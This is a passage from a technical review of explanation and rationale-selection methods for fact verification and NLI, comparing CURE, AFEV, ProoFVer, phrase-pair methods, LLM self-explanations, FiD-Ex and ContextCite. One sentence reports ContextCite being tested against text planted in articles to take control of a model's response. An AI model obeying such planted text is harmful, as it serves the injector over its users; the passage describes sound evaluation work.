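LIAR-PLUS also uses PolitiFact articles, but Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018), in *Where is your Evidence*, extracted its evidence automatically. They took the sentences of each article's closing summary, or the last five sentences if there was no summary, and removed any that stated the verdict. Si and colleagues describe the sentence labels in all three datasets as human annotations, which is doubtful for LIAR-PLUS. In one of their examples, the labelled evidence includes a sentence beginning "Click here for more on", which points readers to an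 explanation of how PolitiFact selects facts to check. CURE selected that sentence, which training on such labels would make more likely.

### Measuring consistency

To test whether the selected words come from the right sentences, Si and colleagues calculate the share of words selected in each sentence. They average it over the evidence sentences (TRO-R) and over the remaining sentences (TRO-N):

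consistency = 1 − TRO-N / TRO-R

On LIAR-PLUS, the token mask kept 40.31% of the words in evidence sentences and 14.91% of the words in other sentences, so consistency was 1 − 0.1491 / 0.4031 ≈ 0.63. A score of 1 means that the mask kept no words from other sentences, 0 means that it kept the same share of words in both, and a negative score means that it kept a larger share from the other sentences. *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, reports the same results and renames the measure "noiselessness".

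Because the measure is a ratio, a method can score well while selecting very little. On HoVer, LIME selected under 10% of the words in evidence sentences but had a consistency of 0.71, because it selected even fewer elsewhere.

The value of 0.63 comes from the results labelled CURE*, in which the evidence sentences are those that CURE itself selected. It must describe the token mask before the intersection, since afterwards no selected words would remain outside those sentences. CURE* therefore measures whether CURE's two masks agree. The results labelled CURE come from the same trained system but use the dataset's sentence labels. The competing methods select only words, so their scores also rely on these labels and are comparable only with the results labelled CURE.

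### Comparison with methods that select one unit

The table gives label accuracy in percent, followed by consistency.

| Method | LIAR-PLUS | HoVer | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMASK | 82.6 / −0.02 | 74.4 / 0.37 | 72.3 / 0.01 |
| FRESH | 43.5 / 0.29 | 60.3 / −0.74 | 61.7 / 0.15 |
| LIME | 30.6 / 0.48 | 50.0 / 0.71 | 69.5 / 0.01 |
| SHAP | 76.4 / 0.01 | 59.8 / 0.09 | 59.6 / −0.01 |
| DiffMask | 58.5 / 0.01 | 71.5 / 0.65 | 67.4 / 0.01 |
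| CURE | 82.1 / 0.52 | 77.0 / 0.75 | 69.5 / 0.41 |
| CURE* | 82.1 / 0.63 | 77.0 / 0.95 | 69.5 / 0.87 |

DiffMask, like CURE, trains a small network to mask the input of a frozen model, but it masks only words.

CURE had the highest consistency on all three datasets, but the size of its lead depends on which version of the measure is used. Si and colleagues describe the gaps between CURE and the other methods as huge, yet when consistency is measured against the datasets' labels, CURE led LIME by only 0.04 on both LIAR-PLUS and HoVer. However, the model was much less accurate on LIME's selections than on CURE's, and did no better than guessing.

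CURE's accuracy was close to that of the frozen model on the full input, which was 83.1% on LIAR-PLUS, 80.0% on HoVer and 71.6% on PolitiHop. On PolitiHop, CURE's accuracy was 69.5%, the same as Ostrowski and colleagues report for always answering "false" on those claims. Macro F1, which gives each label equal weight, would be 27% for that strategy. CURE's was 32% in one table of its paper and 35% in another, so it rarely recognised the other two labels.

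Si and colleagues also compared CURE with methods that select only sentences, including the information bottleneck model. On HoVer, DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline matched the labelled sentences slightly better than CURE did (F1 of 94.3% compared with 93.8%), but its label accuracy was much lower (62.6% compared with 77.0%). Since CURE did not select sentences better, its higher accuracy is more likely to come from using a stronger verification model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the benefit of adding a word mask.

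To evaluate word selection, three annotators marked the relevant tokens in 150 HoVer examples. CURE scored a macro F1 of 67.5% against their choices, compared with 54.2% for LIME, the next best method. But the annotators saw the sentence labels and were told to concentrate on the labelled sentences, which gives an obvious advantage to a method trained on those labels.

CURE also removed fewer irrelevant words than the wetlands example suggests. Its token mask kept about 70% of the words in the HoVer sentences it selected. The annotators marked only 20% of all tokens, or about 30% of the tokens in the evidence sentences if they marked none elsewhere. In one example, checking the claim requires knowing only that a horse trap was built from juniper trees, but CURE also kept the words about the corral and capturing wild horses.

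Annotators also rated 50 rationales from CURE, VMASK and DiffMask. CURE's selected words were rated best at leading readers to the correct label and to the model's label. DiffMask was rated best at avoiding irrelevant words, mainly because it removed almost everything. Si and colleagues call the rating for the model's label "faithfulness", but readers' judgements are evidence only of plausibility.

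### The effect of each loss

Si and colleagues retrained CURE, removing one of three losses at a time, to find out which ones matter. The table again shows accuracy and consistency, measured against the dataset's sentence labels.

| Version | LIAR-PLUS | HoVer | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 82.1 / 0.52 | 77.0 / 0.75 | 69.5 / 0.41 |
| Without consistency loss | 81.3 / 0.26 | 75.9 / 0.74 | 65.3 / 0.37 |
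| Without sentence labels | 77.0 / 0.40 | 73.0 / 0.50 | 69.5 / 0.15 |
| Without token attribution scores | 81.7 / 0.38 | 76.8 / 0.75 | 68.1 / 0.39 |

On HoVer and PolitiHop, sentence labels had the largest effect on consistency. The consistency loss made a large difference only on LIAR-PLUS, where removing it halved the score.

Removing CURE's consistency loss, which connects the two masks, raised F1 for sentence selection from 67.9% to 69.4% on LIAR-PLUS and from 69.5% to 71.2% on PolitiHop, and barely changed it on HoVer. These results are slight evidence against Si and colleagues' suggestion that choosing the right words helps CURE choose the right sentences. The 2024 version accordingly describes the loss as a trade-off between selecting words and selecting sentences.

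### Training on what the test measures

CURE's high consistency comes partly from its training. One loss rewards agreement between the masks, which is what CURE* measures. Another trains the sentence mask on the kind of labels that the comparable version uses for scoring. The other methods in the consistency table had neither training signal. The experiments show that these losses can make the selected words agree with labelled sentences, but consistency measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

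The sentence-label loss would train CURE to discard sentences 2 and 5 even if the frozen model had used them to locate the wetlands. The fidelity loss might not prevent this, because sentence 1 supplies the same information.

Training on the labels seems to have helped CURE find text that preserves the model's output on two datasets. Without the labels, the average distance between the model's outputs for the full input and for the rationale rose from 0.27 to 0.31 on LIAR-PLUS and from 0.23 to 0.35 on HoVer. On PolitiHop, however, the distance fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

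This distance was smaller for CURE than for any other post-hoc method tested, but it measures only sufficiency. Si and colleagues did not test whether the output changes when the selected words are removed. By contrast, the word-masking method MaRC optimises its masks for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) evaluates MaRC on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

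Even as a test of sufficiency, the distance is hard to interpret because the claim is always visible. Jiang and colleagues found that a model labelled 63.7% of HoVer claims correctly when given only the claim, compared with 81.2% when given all the evidence. A baseline with an empty rationale, like the one Carton and colleagues use, would show how much CURE's selections contribute.

CURE also needs sentence labels, which many datasets lack. An earlier system by the same three researchers, described in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-Hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning* (2023), selected only sentences and did not need these labels. The researchers also acknowledge that CURE's sparsity loss can reduce accuracy and makes the results sensitive to the chosen weights.

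### Dividing the claim instead

A later system, AFEV, gets finer detail by dividing the claim and leaving the evidence sentences whole. In *Fact in Fragments*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use the language model GPT-3.5 to break a claim into simple facts, one at a time. For each fact, a search finds five candidate sentences and a ranking model keeps the best two. GPT-3.5 then gives a verdict on the fact with a one-sentence explanation, and uses both to write the next fact.

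One of their claims mentions an unnamed Catalan football club and an ambassador of that club who starred in a film. The first fact is about the club's training ground. Checking it shows that the club is FC Barcelona, so the next fact can refer to an ambassador of FC Barcelona, which is much easier to search for.

AFEV's accuracy was higher than CURE's on all three datasets:

| System | LIAR-PLUS | HoVer | PolitiHop |
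|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 82.1 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| AFEV | 83.7 | 78.9 | 74.1 |

These gains show that a system can verify multi-hop claims at least as accurately without selecting individual words. Because AFEV also uses a much larger language model, they do not show that dividing the claim is better than masking words. Unlike CURE's masks, AFEV's output shows which sentences were retrieved for each part of the claim. But GPT-3.5 writes the explanations itself, and the method does not test whether they describe how the model reached its verdicts.

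## Linking words and phrases across claim and evidence

Labelling an NLI pair or verifying a claim requires comparing two texts. A rationale lists sentences or words but does not show which part of one text the model compared with which part of the other. Several methods try to show this by selecting pairs of words or phrases, one from each text.

### What a list of words leaves out

One SNLI pair describes a man who "sits on a couch" in one sentence and is "laying down on the couch" in the other. Neither "sits" nor "laying" suggests a contradiction by itself. Highlighting both words is correct, but the highlight would look the same for a model that had learned to associate each word separately with contradictions.

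Scores for single words can have the same problem. The table shows two models' made-up confidences in "contradiction" when one or both words are masked and the rest of the text is unchanged.

| Words kept | Model that compares the words | Model that adds separate clues |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only "sits" | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Only "laying" | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, averages how much a word adds when the other word is absent and when it is present. For "sits", the calculation is

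- comparing model: ½ × (0.35 − 0.35) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.30
- adding model: ½ × (0.65 − 0.35) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.30

The score for "laying" is also 0.30 in both models, so these scores cannot distinguish the models. Bivariate Shapley, a version for pairs, counts only the cases where the other word is present. The pair scores 0.30 in the comparing model and still scores 0.15 in the adding model, where the words do not interact. A high-scoring pair may therefore consist of two words that matter separately.

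Links become more useful as the texts get longer. Sun's thesis gives the example of the FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the US. The most important single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but they don't show a reader much about how to check the claim. Linking "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County" shows which phrases to compare.

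### Phrase pairs marked by people

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) collected annotations for 7,071 examples from SNLI and FEVER in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* to find out which links people consider important. Three annotators saw each example with its correct label. They paired phrases from the two texts and marked each pair as synonyms, as antonyms or as a general term and a more specific one. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would mark "women" and "men" as antonyms, and also "running" and "walking".

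Annotators often disagreed about the exact phrases. In SNLI, all three marked only 24% of the longer phrase pairs identically, but the share rose to 65% when phrases with at least one word in common counted as matching. When all three chose the same pair, they usually agreed on its type.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues then removed phrase pairs from the inputs of six BERT and RoBERTa models. Removing the short pairs that people had selected as most relevant to the label, such as antonyms for a contradiction, lowered confidence more per word than removing random pairs. It also lowered confidence more than removing one human-selected phrase and one random phrase, except for entailment in SNLI. Both phrases in a human-selected pair therefore usually affected the models' confidence. For the longer phrases in FEVER, however, removing random pairs mostly had a larger effect, probably because the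 human-selected phrases included many irrelevant words.

### Building phrase pairs from a model

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also introduced a method for extracting phrase pairs from a trained model:

1. Give every pair of tokens from the two texts a score for how strongly the model links them, for example from its attention weights.
2. Treat the tokens as points in a network and the scores as the strengths of the connections between them. Connect only tokens from different texts.
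3. Divide the network into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them, using the Louvain algorithm, which was developed for large networks.
4. Within each group, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into a phrase, and pair the phrases from the two texts.

Suppose the scores for the couch example are as follows, leaving out the other words:

| Premise word | "laying" | "down" | "couch" |
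|---|---|---|---|
| "sits" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "couch" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The algorithm puts "sits", "laying" and "down" in one group and the two occurrences of "couch" in another. The resulting pairs are "sits" with "laying down" and "couch" with "couch".

This method avoids testing every possible combination of phrases, but a phrase may start or end in an awkward place. It also doesn't identify the type of relation, so it would present a contradictory pair such as "sits" and "laying down" in the same way as the matching pair "couch" and "couch".

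### Single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs compared

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared phrase pairs with token pairs and single tokens as explanations. They used the Transformer models BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER. They calculated each kind of explanation separately from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, which gave 12 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method.

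The study is part of Sun's thesis and uses the thesis's removal tests, which count how many labels change after removal and allow every explanation the same number of tokens. The phrase pairs determine that number. For example, if the top three pairs contained 11 different tokens, the other explanations could also use 11.

Single tokens were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 cases and token pairs in the other 5. Phrase pairs were never the most comprehensive, probably because they include words that make a phrase readable but do not affect the prediction. They were the most sufficient in 7 cases, compared with 3 for single tokens. The sufficiency results call for some caution because the paper's formula gives higher scores to better explanations, while its chart captions describe lower scores as better.

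Single tokens always beat random tokens on sufficiency, but token pairs and phrase pairs did not consistently beat random pairs on FEVER. The random baseline for phrase pairs also consisted of phrases, so some of the advantage of phrase pairs may come from keeping neighbouring words together, which leaves the model with more natural text.

These tests also don't measure whether a method linked the right words. Masking "sits" and "laying" has the same effect whether an explanation pairs the two words or lists them separately, so the results show only which method selected better words.

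### Finding the words is easier than pairing them

The comparison with human annotations does test the links. The table gives average precision in percent for explanations of BERT. This score is high when the words or pairs that people marked rank near the top. To score well in the last column, a method must find the right pairs, while the other columns only require the right words.

| Dataset and method | Single tokens: words | Phrase pairs: words | Phrase pairs: pairs |
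|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Shapley | 75.5 | 75.6 | 30.2 |
| SNLI, attention | 77.6 | 78.3 | 57.4 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 70.7 | 76.5 | 39.4 |
| SNLI, random | 76.3 | 77.0 | 33.8 |
| FEVER, Shapley | 58.1 | 67.0 | 19.9 |
| FEVER, attention | 56.9 | 68.7 | 28.1 |
| FEVER, integrated gradients | 61.1 | 72.2 | 27.5 |
| FEVER, random | 63.1 | 67.5 | 19.3 |

Across both models, single tokens matched the human-annotated words less well than random tokens did in 10 of 12 cases. Phrase pairs always did better than single tokens but fell below their own random baseline in 5 cases. On FEVER, the reference words came from human-annotated pairs, which may favour methods that also select pairs.

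Scores for complete pairs were much lower than scores for words. Even the best result for BERT on FEVER was only about 9 points above random. A person may therefore not have linked the two phrases that an explanation links, and a low score is not enough to tell whether the model linked them.

### Can another model predict the answer?

An explanation is simulatable if it helps someone predict what a model will answer. Sun and colleagues used models instead of people to make these predictions. They trained one simulator to predict the original model's labels from ordinary inputs, and others to predict them from inputs with the explanation marked by symbols and rank numbers. The gain in F1 over the first simulator measures how much the explanation helped.

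Sun and colleagues report that phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 cases, although phrase pairs scored highest in 10 in their detailed results. The largest gain from phrase pairs was 7.9 points, for BART on SNLI with Shapley values, where single tokens gave a gain of 8.3 points.

The advantage also depended on the format. When the program added the explanation to the end of the input instead of marking it within the text, phrase pairs still ranked first in all six cases for BART but in only two of six for BERT.

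The simulators received explanations during both training and testing. Sun and colleagues assume the explanations cannot reveal the label because they contain only words from the input. But a simulator may learn that certain patterns of marks accompany certain labels, much like the codes that jointly trained selectors can develop. That would raise its score without showing that the explanation is clear.

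People may also respond differently from a small trained network. The experiment did not test whole sentences as explanations, so it cannot show whether a sentence or a set of phrase pairs is more useful.

### Building the verdict from phrase relations

Phrase pairs normally explain a verdict that a model has already reached. *ProoFVer* reverses the order by generating the pairs first and deriving the verdict from them. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, trained BART to read a claim with five retrieved evidence sentences and write a proof. Each step of the proof contains a phrase copied from the claim, a phrase copied from the evidence and one of six relations:

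| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The phrases mean the same |
| Forward entailment | The claim phrase follows from the evidence phrase |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence phrase is too general to establish the claim phrase |
| Negation | One phrase denies the other |
| Alternation | The phrases cannot both be true, but both could be false |
| Independence | Neither phrase settles the other |

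The program works through the claim from left to right. It then feeds the sequence of relations into a finite automaton, which follows fixed rules to move between the states "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and its final state is the verdict.

For the Crawford claim, a proof could pair "Joan Crawford" with "Crawford" and "has had four marriages" with "married four times". Both relations are equivalence, so the verdict is "supported". If the evidence contained "married three times" instead, the second relation would be alternation and the verdict would be "refuted".

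FEVER has no such proofs to learn from, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically. They aligned phrases in the claim and evidence, assigned relations using dictionaries and databases, and discarded sequences that led to the wrong label. They chose among the remaining sequences using records of how annotators had altered Wikipedia facts to write the claims. Without this last step, label accuracy on the development set fell from 80.2% to 58.3%.

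ProoFVer had a label accuracy of 79.3% on the FEVER test set. Two earlier classifiers that used the same evidence retrieval, CorefBERT and KGAT, scored 76.0% and 74.1%. The difference was much larger on symmetric FEVER, where clues in the claim are useless. ProoFVer scored 81.7% on that set, CorefBERT 68.5% and KGAT 65.7%. This is good evidence that ProoFVer relied more on the evidence than the other two did, though its training also used extra resources.

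### How well the proofs match human rationales

Krishna and colleagues also compared the evidence words in the proofs with human rationales for 300 claims. The rationales came from records of how annotators had written the claims. One claim was that the film *No Country for Old Men* "was selected as the best of 2007 by the grave digger". The annotator had replaced "National Board of Review", so the replaced words became the rationale.

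The words ProoFVer selected had a token F-score of 93.28%, compared with 87.61% for the words with the most attention in CorefBERT and 86.42% for those in KGAT. The comparison left out phrases that ProoFVer marked as equivalent, which removed most of the irrelevant text. For CorefBERT and KGAT, it used the attention cutoff that gave the best score on each claim, which favours them because a user would not know the best cutoff.

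ProoFVer had an advantage too, because the records that supplied the human rationales for these claims also helped determine the relations in its training proofs. It had therefore learned to locate the kind of change the test measured, while the attention weights had no such training.

### What a ProoFVer proof guarantees

Krishna and colleagues call the proofs "faithful by construction" because the sequence of relations alone determines the verdict. This guarantee is stronger than a post-hoc explanation's, but it covers only the last stage. The automaton receives only the relations, so the verdict would not change if the proof paired "has had four marriages" with an irrelevant phrase but still marked the relation as equivalence.

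The proof also doesn't explain why BART generated a particular relation. BART processes the whole claim and all the evidence before it generates the proof, so the relation may depend on a different sentence or on a clue such as "did not" in the claim. Select-then-predict models have a similar problem because their selectors also process the full text. One possible check is to edit the evidence phrase in a step and see whether BART then generates a different relation.

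The proofs do make some errors easy to locate. For the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh", the evidence was that the song is a single by DJ Fresh. ProoFVer marked "is mistakenly attributed" as following from "is a single by" and predicted "supported". When Krishna and colleagues deleted "mistakenly", the relations did not change.

Other errors come from the logic itself. The claim that the series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy" is false, but ProoFVer treated "neither" and "nor" as two negations that cancelled out, and labelled the claim "supported". ProoFVer also cannot represent a period of time as a range, so when a claim gave the wrong start and end years for North Vietnam, it compared each year separately, found two conflicts and labelled the claim "not enough information".

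### Using links to guide written explanations

A written explanation can state a relation that a highlight only implies, but it may not describe what the model did. Sun's thesis includes two methods that use highlights to keep written explanations closer to the model's decision.

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces G-TEx. This method trains a model to predict labels, then extracts the single tokens, token pairs or phrase pairs that matter most to its predictions. A second version of the model learns to produce both a label and an explanation, using an added network layer that passes information between the selected tokens.

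To test the explanations, Yuan and colleagues inserted random adjectives into the input. If an adjective changed the prediction, the new explanation should mention it. The table shows the percentage of all examples that failed this test with the language model T5. ComVE is a dataset of questions about which of two statements contradicts common sense.

| Guidance | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 69.0 |
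| Single tokens | 11.1 | 57.5 |
| Token pairs | 11.0 | 76.9 |
| Phrase pairs | 10.1 | 76.4 |

On e-SNLI, all three kinds of guidance reduced failures by a similar amount. Results varied by 1 to 2 points between training runs, so the differences are too small to show that links are better than single tokens. On ComVE, where one part of the input was always the same question, single tokens helped and pairs made the explanations worse. The test detects only one kind of failure, because an explanation can mention an influential word and still misstate its role.

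The second method, CLUE, from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), explains why a model is uncertain about a claim. It extracts pairs of phrases that link the claim to either of two evidence passages, or the passages to each other. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreement, disagreement or unrelated. The model being explained then receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation based on them.

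The test again inserts words, but measures the correlation between how much a word changes the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentions it. This correlation was negative for all three language models on both datasets when no phrase pairs were supplied. It was positive in every case after supplying phrase pairs and directing the model's attention to them, but never higher than 0.102. The explanations mentioned at most 44% of the pairs supplied, and fragmentary phrases sometimes led to poor explanations.

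CLUE adds the type of relation, which the Louvain method leaves out, but GPT-4o assigns the label rather than the model whose uncertainty CLUE explains. If GPT-4o labels two phrases as conflicting, the explanation may cite that conflict even when the model being explained treated them as agreeing.

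## Large language models that point to their own evidence

A general-purpose language model can classify a text and select a rationale without added components. For example, a user can give it the Crawford passage and the claim about her four marriages, ask whether the passage supports the claim, and then ask which words or sentences supported the answer. The reply to the second question is a self-explanation, a model's explanation of its own answer, given when asked.

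A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. When a user asks for evidence after the model has answered "supported", that text includes the claim, the passage, the answer and the request. The model can then list words that would justify "supported" to a reader without using a record of how it reached its answer. Another person or model could write a similar list from the same passage and answer.

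The model's answer therefore does not have to depend on the text it names as evidence. Asking for the evidence before the label lets the label depend on the named words, but the model can still use the rest of the passage. To guarantee that the model uses only the named words from the passage, as a select-then-predict model does, a program would have to delete the rest before the model answers.

### Words named by four open models

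*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares such lists with human rationales. Its 2026 version tests four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models judged the sentiment of film-review sentences, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and verified claims about climate change. In the first two tasks, Brandl and Eberle asked a model for a rationale only if it had classified the text correctly.

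The climate claims come from Climate-Fever, a dataset that pairs each claim with five statements retrieved automatically from Wikipedia. Brandl and Eberle selected 104 claims with 520 statements, although the paper's appendix gives 102 and 510. Three annotators marked words that supported or contradicted each claim and then labelled the claim. The models also named words before giving the claim's label.

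Agreement among the annotators was low, with an average kappa of 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, specifies neither a period nor a place. Some of the statements paired with it covered particular years, and one mentioned bears without saying that they were polar bears. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether such statements were evidence.

The models agreed with the combined human annotations even less on this task:

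| Task | Kappa between model and human rationales |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour in news articles | 0.12–0.48 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

Gemma3 scored 0.24 on the climate claims, and the other models scored 0.12 to 0.18. These scores include only the statements that a model classified correctly, and even Gemma3 had a macro F1 of only 54% on that classification. The human figure of 0.36 is not a strict upper limit for the models, because it comes from comparing individual annotators with each other on all the statements, while each model was compared with a combined annotation on only those it classified correctly.

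People and models favoured the same words, such as "global", "sea" and "ice", so they probably disagreed mostly about which statements were relevant and which occurrences of these words to mark. Long or complicated text does not explain the low agreement, because the climate statements had simpler grammar than the film reviews and were much shorter in total than the news articles.

### Masking the words a model has named

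Brandl and Eberle gradually masked the named words to test whether they affected the answer. They tracked the gap between the model's probability for the correct answer and its probability for the alternative. On film reviews and two of the forced-labour categories, masking the named words narrowed this gap, so those words generally mattered.

Brandl and Eberle did not run this test on the climate claims because, they said, there is no clear procedure for applying gradient-based methods to a collection of separate statements. That is a reason to leave out the gradient-based methods, but they could still have masked the words that the models named. The study therefore provides no evidence that the words named for a claim influenced its verdict.

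The order of masking also matters. The gap fell most steeply at the start when a procedure searched the named words at each step for those whose removal would narrow it most. This procedure ranks words by the same effect that the test measures, which partly explains the steep start. When Brandl and Eberle masked a model's named words in random order, the gap narrowed less and did not drop sharply at the start.

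Human rationales received the same favourable ordering, so comparing them with the models' rationales is fair. Over the first 10% of text masked, masking the words the models selected had at least as much effect as masking the words people had marked. The comparison with post-hoc methods is less fair, because those methods had to use their own rankings. They also gave high scores to formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text. The model may depend on such tokens, even though a reader would not call them evidence.

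A drop in confidence when the words a model cites are masked does not show that the model can identify what caused its answer. In a review that calls a film "funny", almost anyone would cite "funny" as the reason for a positive label, and masking it would lower most models' confidence. A model could therefore pass this test by citing the words that another reader would cite.

### Pointing by sentence number

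A model that writes out its evidence word by word can also misquote the passage or invent a sentence. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2021) made their model point to sentences instead. Their program puts a marker such as S1 or S2 in front of each sentence. The model, a 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5, writes a label followed by the markers of its evidence. For the Crawford claim, it would write "supported" and S3, and the program would display the third sentence exactly as it appears in the passage.

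Lakhotia and colleagues trained the model on labels and human evidence from five ERASER datasets. The table shows how the results changed when the model wrote markers instead of whole sentences. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Label accuracy | Token F1 against human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 92.9 → 92.9 | 70.7 → 83.4 |
| MultiRC | 78.1 → 78.5 | 67.8 → 71.9 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 → 73.6 | 47.0 → 51.1 |
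| Film reviews | 90.5 → 89.0 | 29.3 → 57.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 66.3 → 63.1 | 14.6 → 29.8 |

The model's evidence matched human annotations more closely on every dataset, but accuracy rose clearly only on BoolQ and fell on two others. On FEVER, the model became much better at identifying the annotated sentences but no better at judging claims. This is possible because the model outputs the label before the evidence and reads the entire passage regardless of which sentences it identifies.

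A model that cites evidence by sentence marker cannot misquote the input, but it can still invent a marker. Lakhotia and colleagues examined 50 BoolQ examples where the model's evidence differed from the annotation. In 4% of them, the model had named a marker that did not exist in the input, an error that a program can catch. In another 36%, the selected sentences overlapped with the annotated ones and were adequate evidence by themselves, so part of the measured error came from incomplete annotations.

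Lakhotia and colleagues did not measure sufficiency or comprehensiveness for FiD-Ex. They argued that these measures don't apply because they aimed to give users evidence for a prediction. That aim is reasonable for a citation, but it means FiD-Ex does not explain how the model reached its label.

VeriTrail uses the same technique with newer language models. Other systems use a model trained or prompted to attach citations to each statement it writes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations corroborative because they identify text that supports a statement. A contributive citation identifies text that caused the model to write the statement.

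Corroborative and contributive citations can differ even when the model is right. A large language model may have learned about Joan Crawford's marriages in training and label the claim correctly without using the passage. "Crawford married four times" would then be a good corroborative citation, but there would be no contributive citation. If the model instead misread a sentence and answered wrongly, that sentence would be the contributive citation even though it did not support the answer.

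### Estimating each sentence's effect by removal

ContextCite looks for contributive citations by repeatedly removing sentences:

1. Let the model answer from the full text, then split the text into sentences.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability.
3. Delete the dropped sentences and calculate the probability p that the model would now give the same answer.
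4. Convert p to ln(p / (1 − p)), its logit. Unlike a probability, a logit has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to predict with a weighted sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new masks, then find the weights that best predict the logits from the masks.

With vᵢ equal to 1 if sentence i is present and 0 otherwise, the last step fits

logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. This approach applies LIME to sentences and generated answers. Lasso, the fitting method, penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. It therefore works best when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true.

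In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 random masks, too few for ordinary fitting to determine 98 separate weights. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

The usual alternative, leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time and needs a run of the model for each. The Wikipedia articles in one of the test datasets had 166 sentences on average and up to 872. Removing sentences singly also misses redundant evidence. Suppose again that a model falls back on the sentence about Crawford's divorces when the one about her four marriages is missing. With invented probabilities, and assuming the other sentences don't matter:

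| Evidence kept | Probability of "supported" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| "Four times" only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Divorces only | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Leave-one-out gives the first sentence a score of about 0.2 logits and the second a score of 0. ContextCite's random masks drop both sentences in about a quarter of runs. Without the Lasso penalty, the fitted weights would be about 1.6 and 1.4, so ContextCite finds both pieces of evidence. However, the similar weights do not show that the model used only the first sentence when both were present.

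### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. They measured how far the probability of a generated sentence fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring source sentences. They also tested whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With just 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention. Average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi.

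Like ERASER's tests of LIME, these tests use the same kind of removal that produces the scores. A test with planted instructions is more independent, and it has a clearer cause to find than most other experiments on evidence selection. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text into articles that was designed to take control of the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

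The scores can also help detect wrong answers. Llama was better at distinguishing right from wrong answers when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences, rather than the whole text, and asked whether they supported its earlier answer. A contributive citation that doesn't support the answer is a sign that the answer may be wrong, and corroborative citations can't provide this warning.

None of these experiments used NLI or FEVER. ContextCite could score the evidence for a verdict by treating "supported" as the generated answer. It can also score single words, but a long passage then has many more scores to estimate, and deleting words at random leaves ungrammatical text.

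### Faster successors

Even 32 extra runs per answer require a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers several approximations to leave-one-out. In one, a smaller model filters out some sources before the large model scores the rest. Using a smaller proxy model or keeping fewer sources saves time but makes the scores less accurate.

AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), requires no new removals. It uses the attention weights that a model already calculates while writing its answer. A Transformer has many attention heads, each of which separately distributes attention over the earlier text. Averaging the weights across all heads gives unreliable scores because only some heads attend to the evidence.

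In one example, the question was about the shortest of a player's three field goals in an American football game. One head concentrated on the three distances, "27", "21" and "25", while two others focused on unrelated parts of the text. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

score of a source = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to that source in head h)

The program learns the coefficients θₕ once for each language model, by randomly removing text from training examples and measuring the effects. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients. To score the sources of a new answer, the program multiplies the stored attention weights by these coefficients and adds the products.

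AT2 was about as accurate as methods that perform many removals for every answer, and several times more efficient. Its formula works for both words and sentences. However, its scores only predict the effects of removal, so they could be wrong for texts that differ from the training examples. ContextCite instead measures those effects for each answer.

### Do the usual tests suit self-explanations?

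Methods such as ContextCite and AT2 calculate evidence from a model's behaviour or internal activity, whereas a self-explanation is simply more generated text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit it. They give three main reasons:

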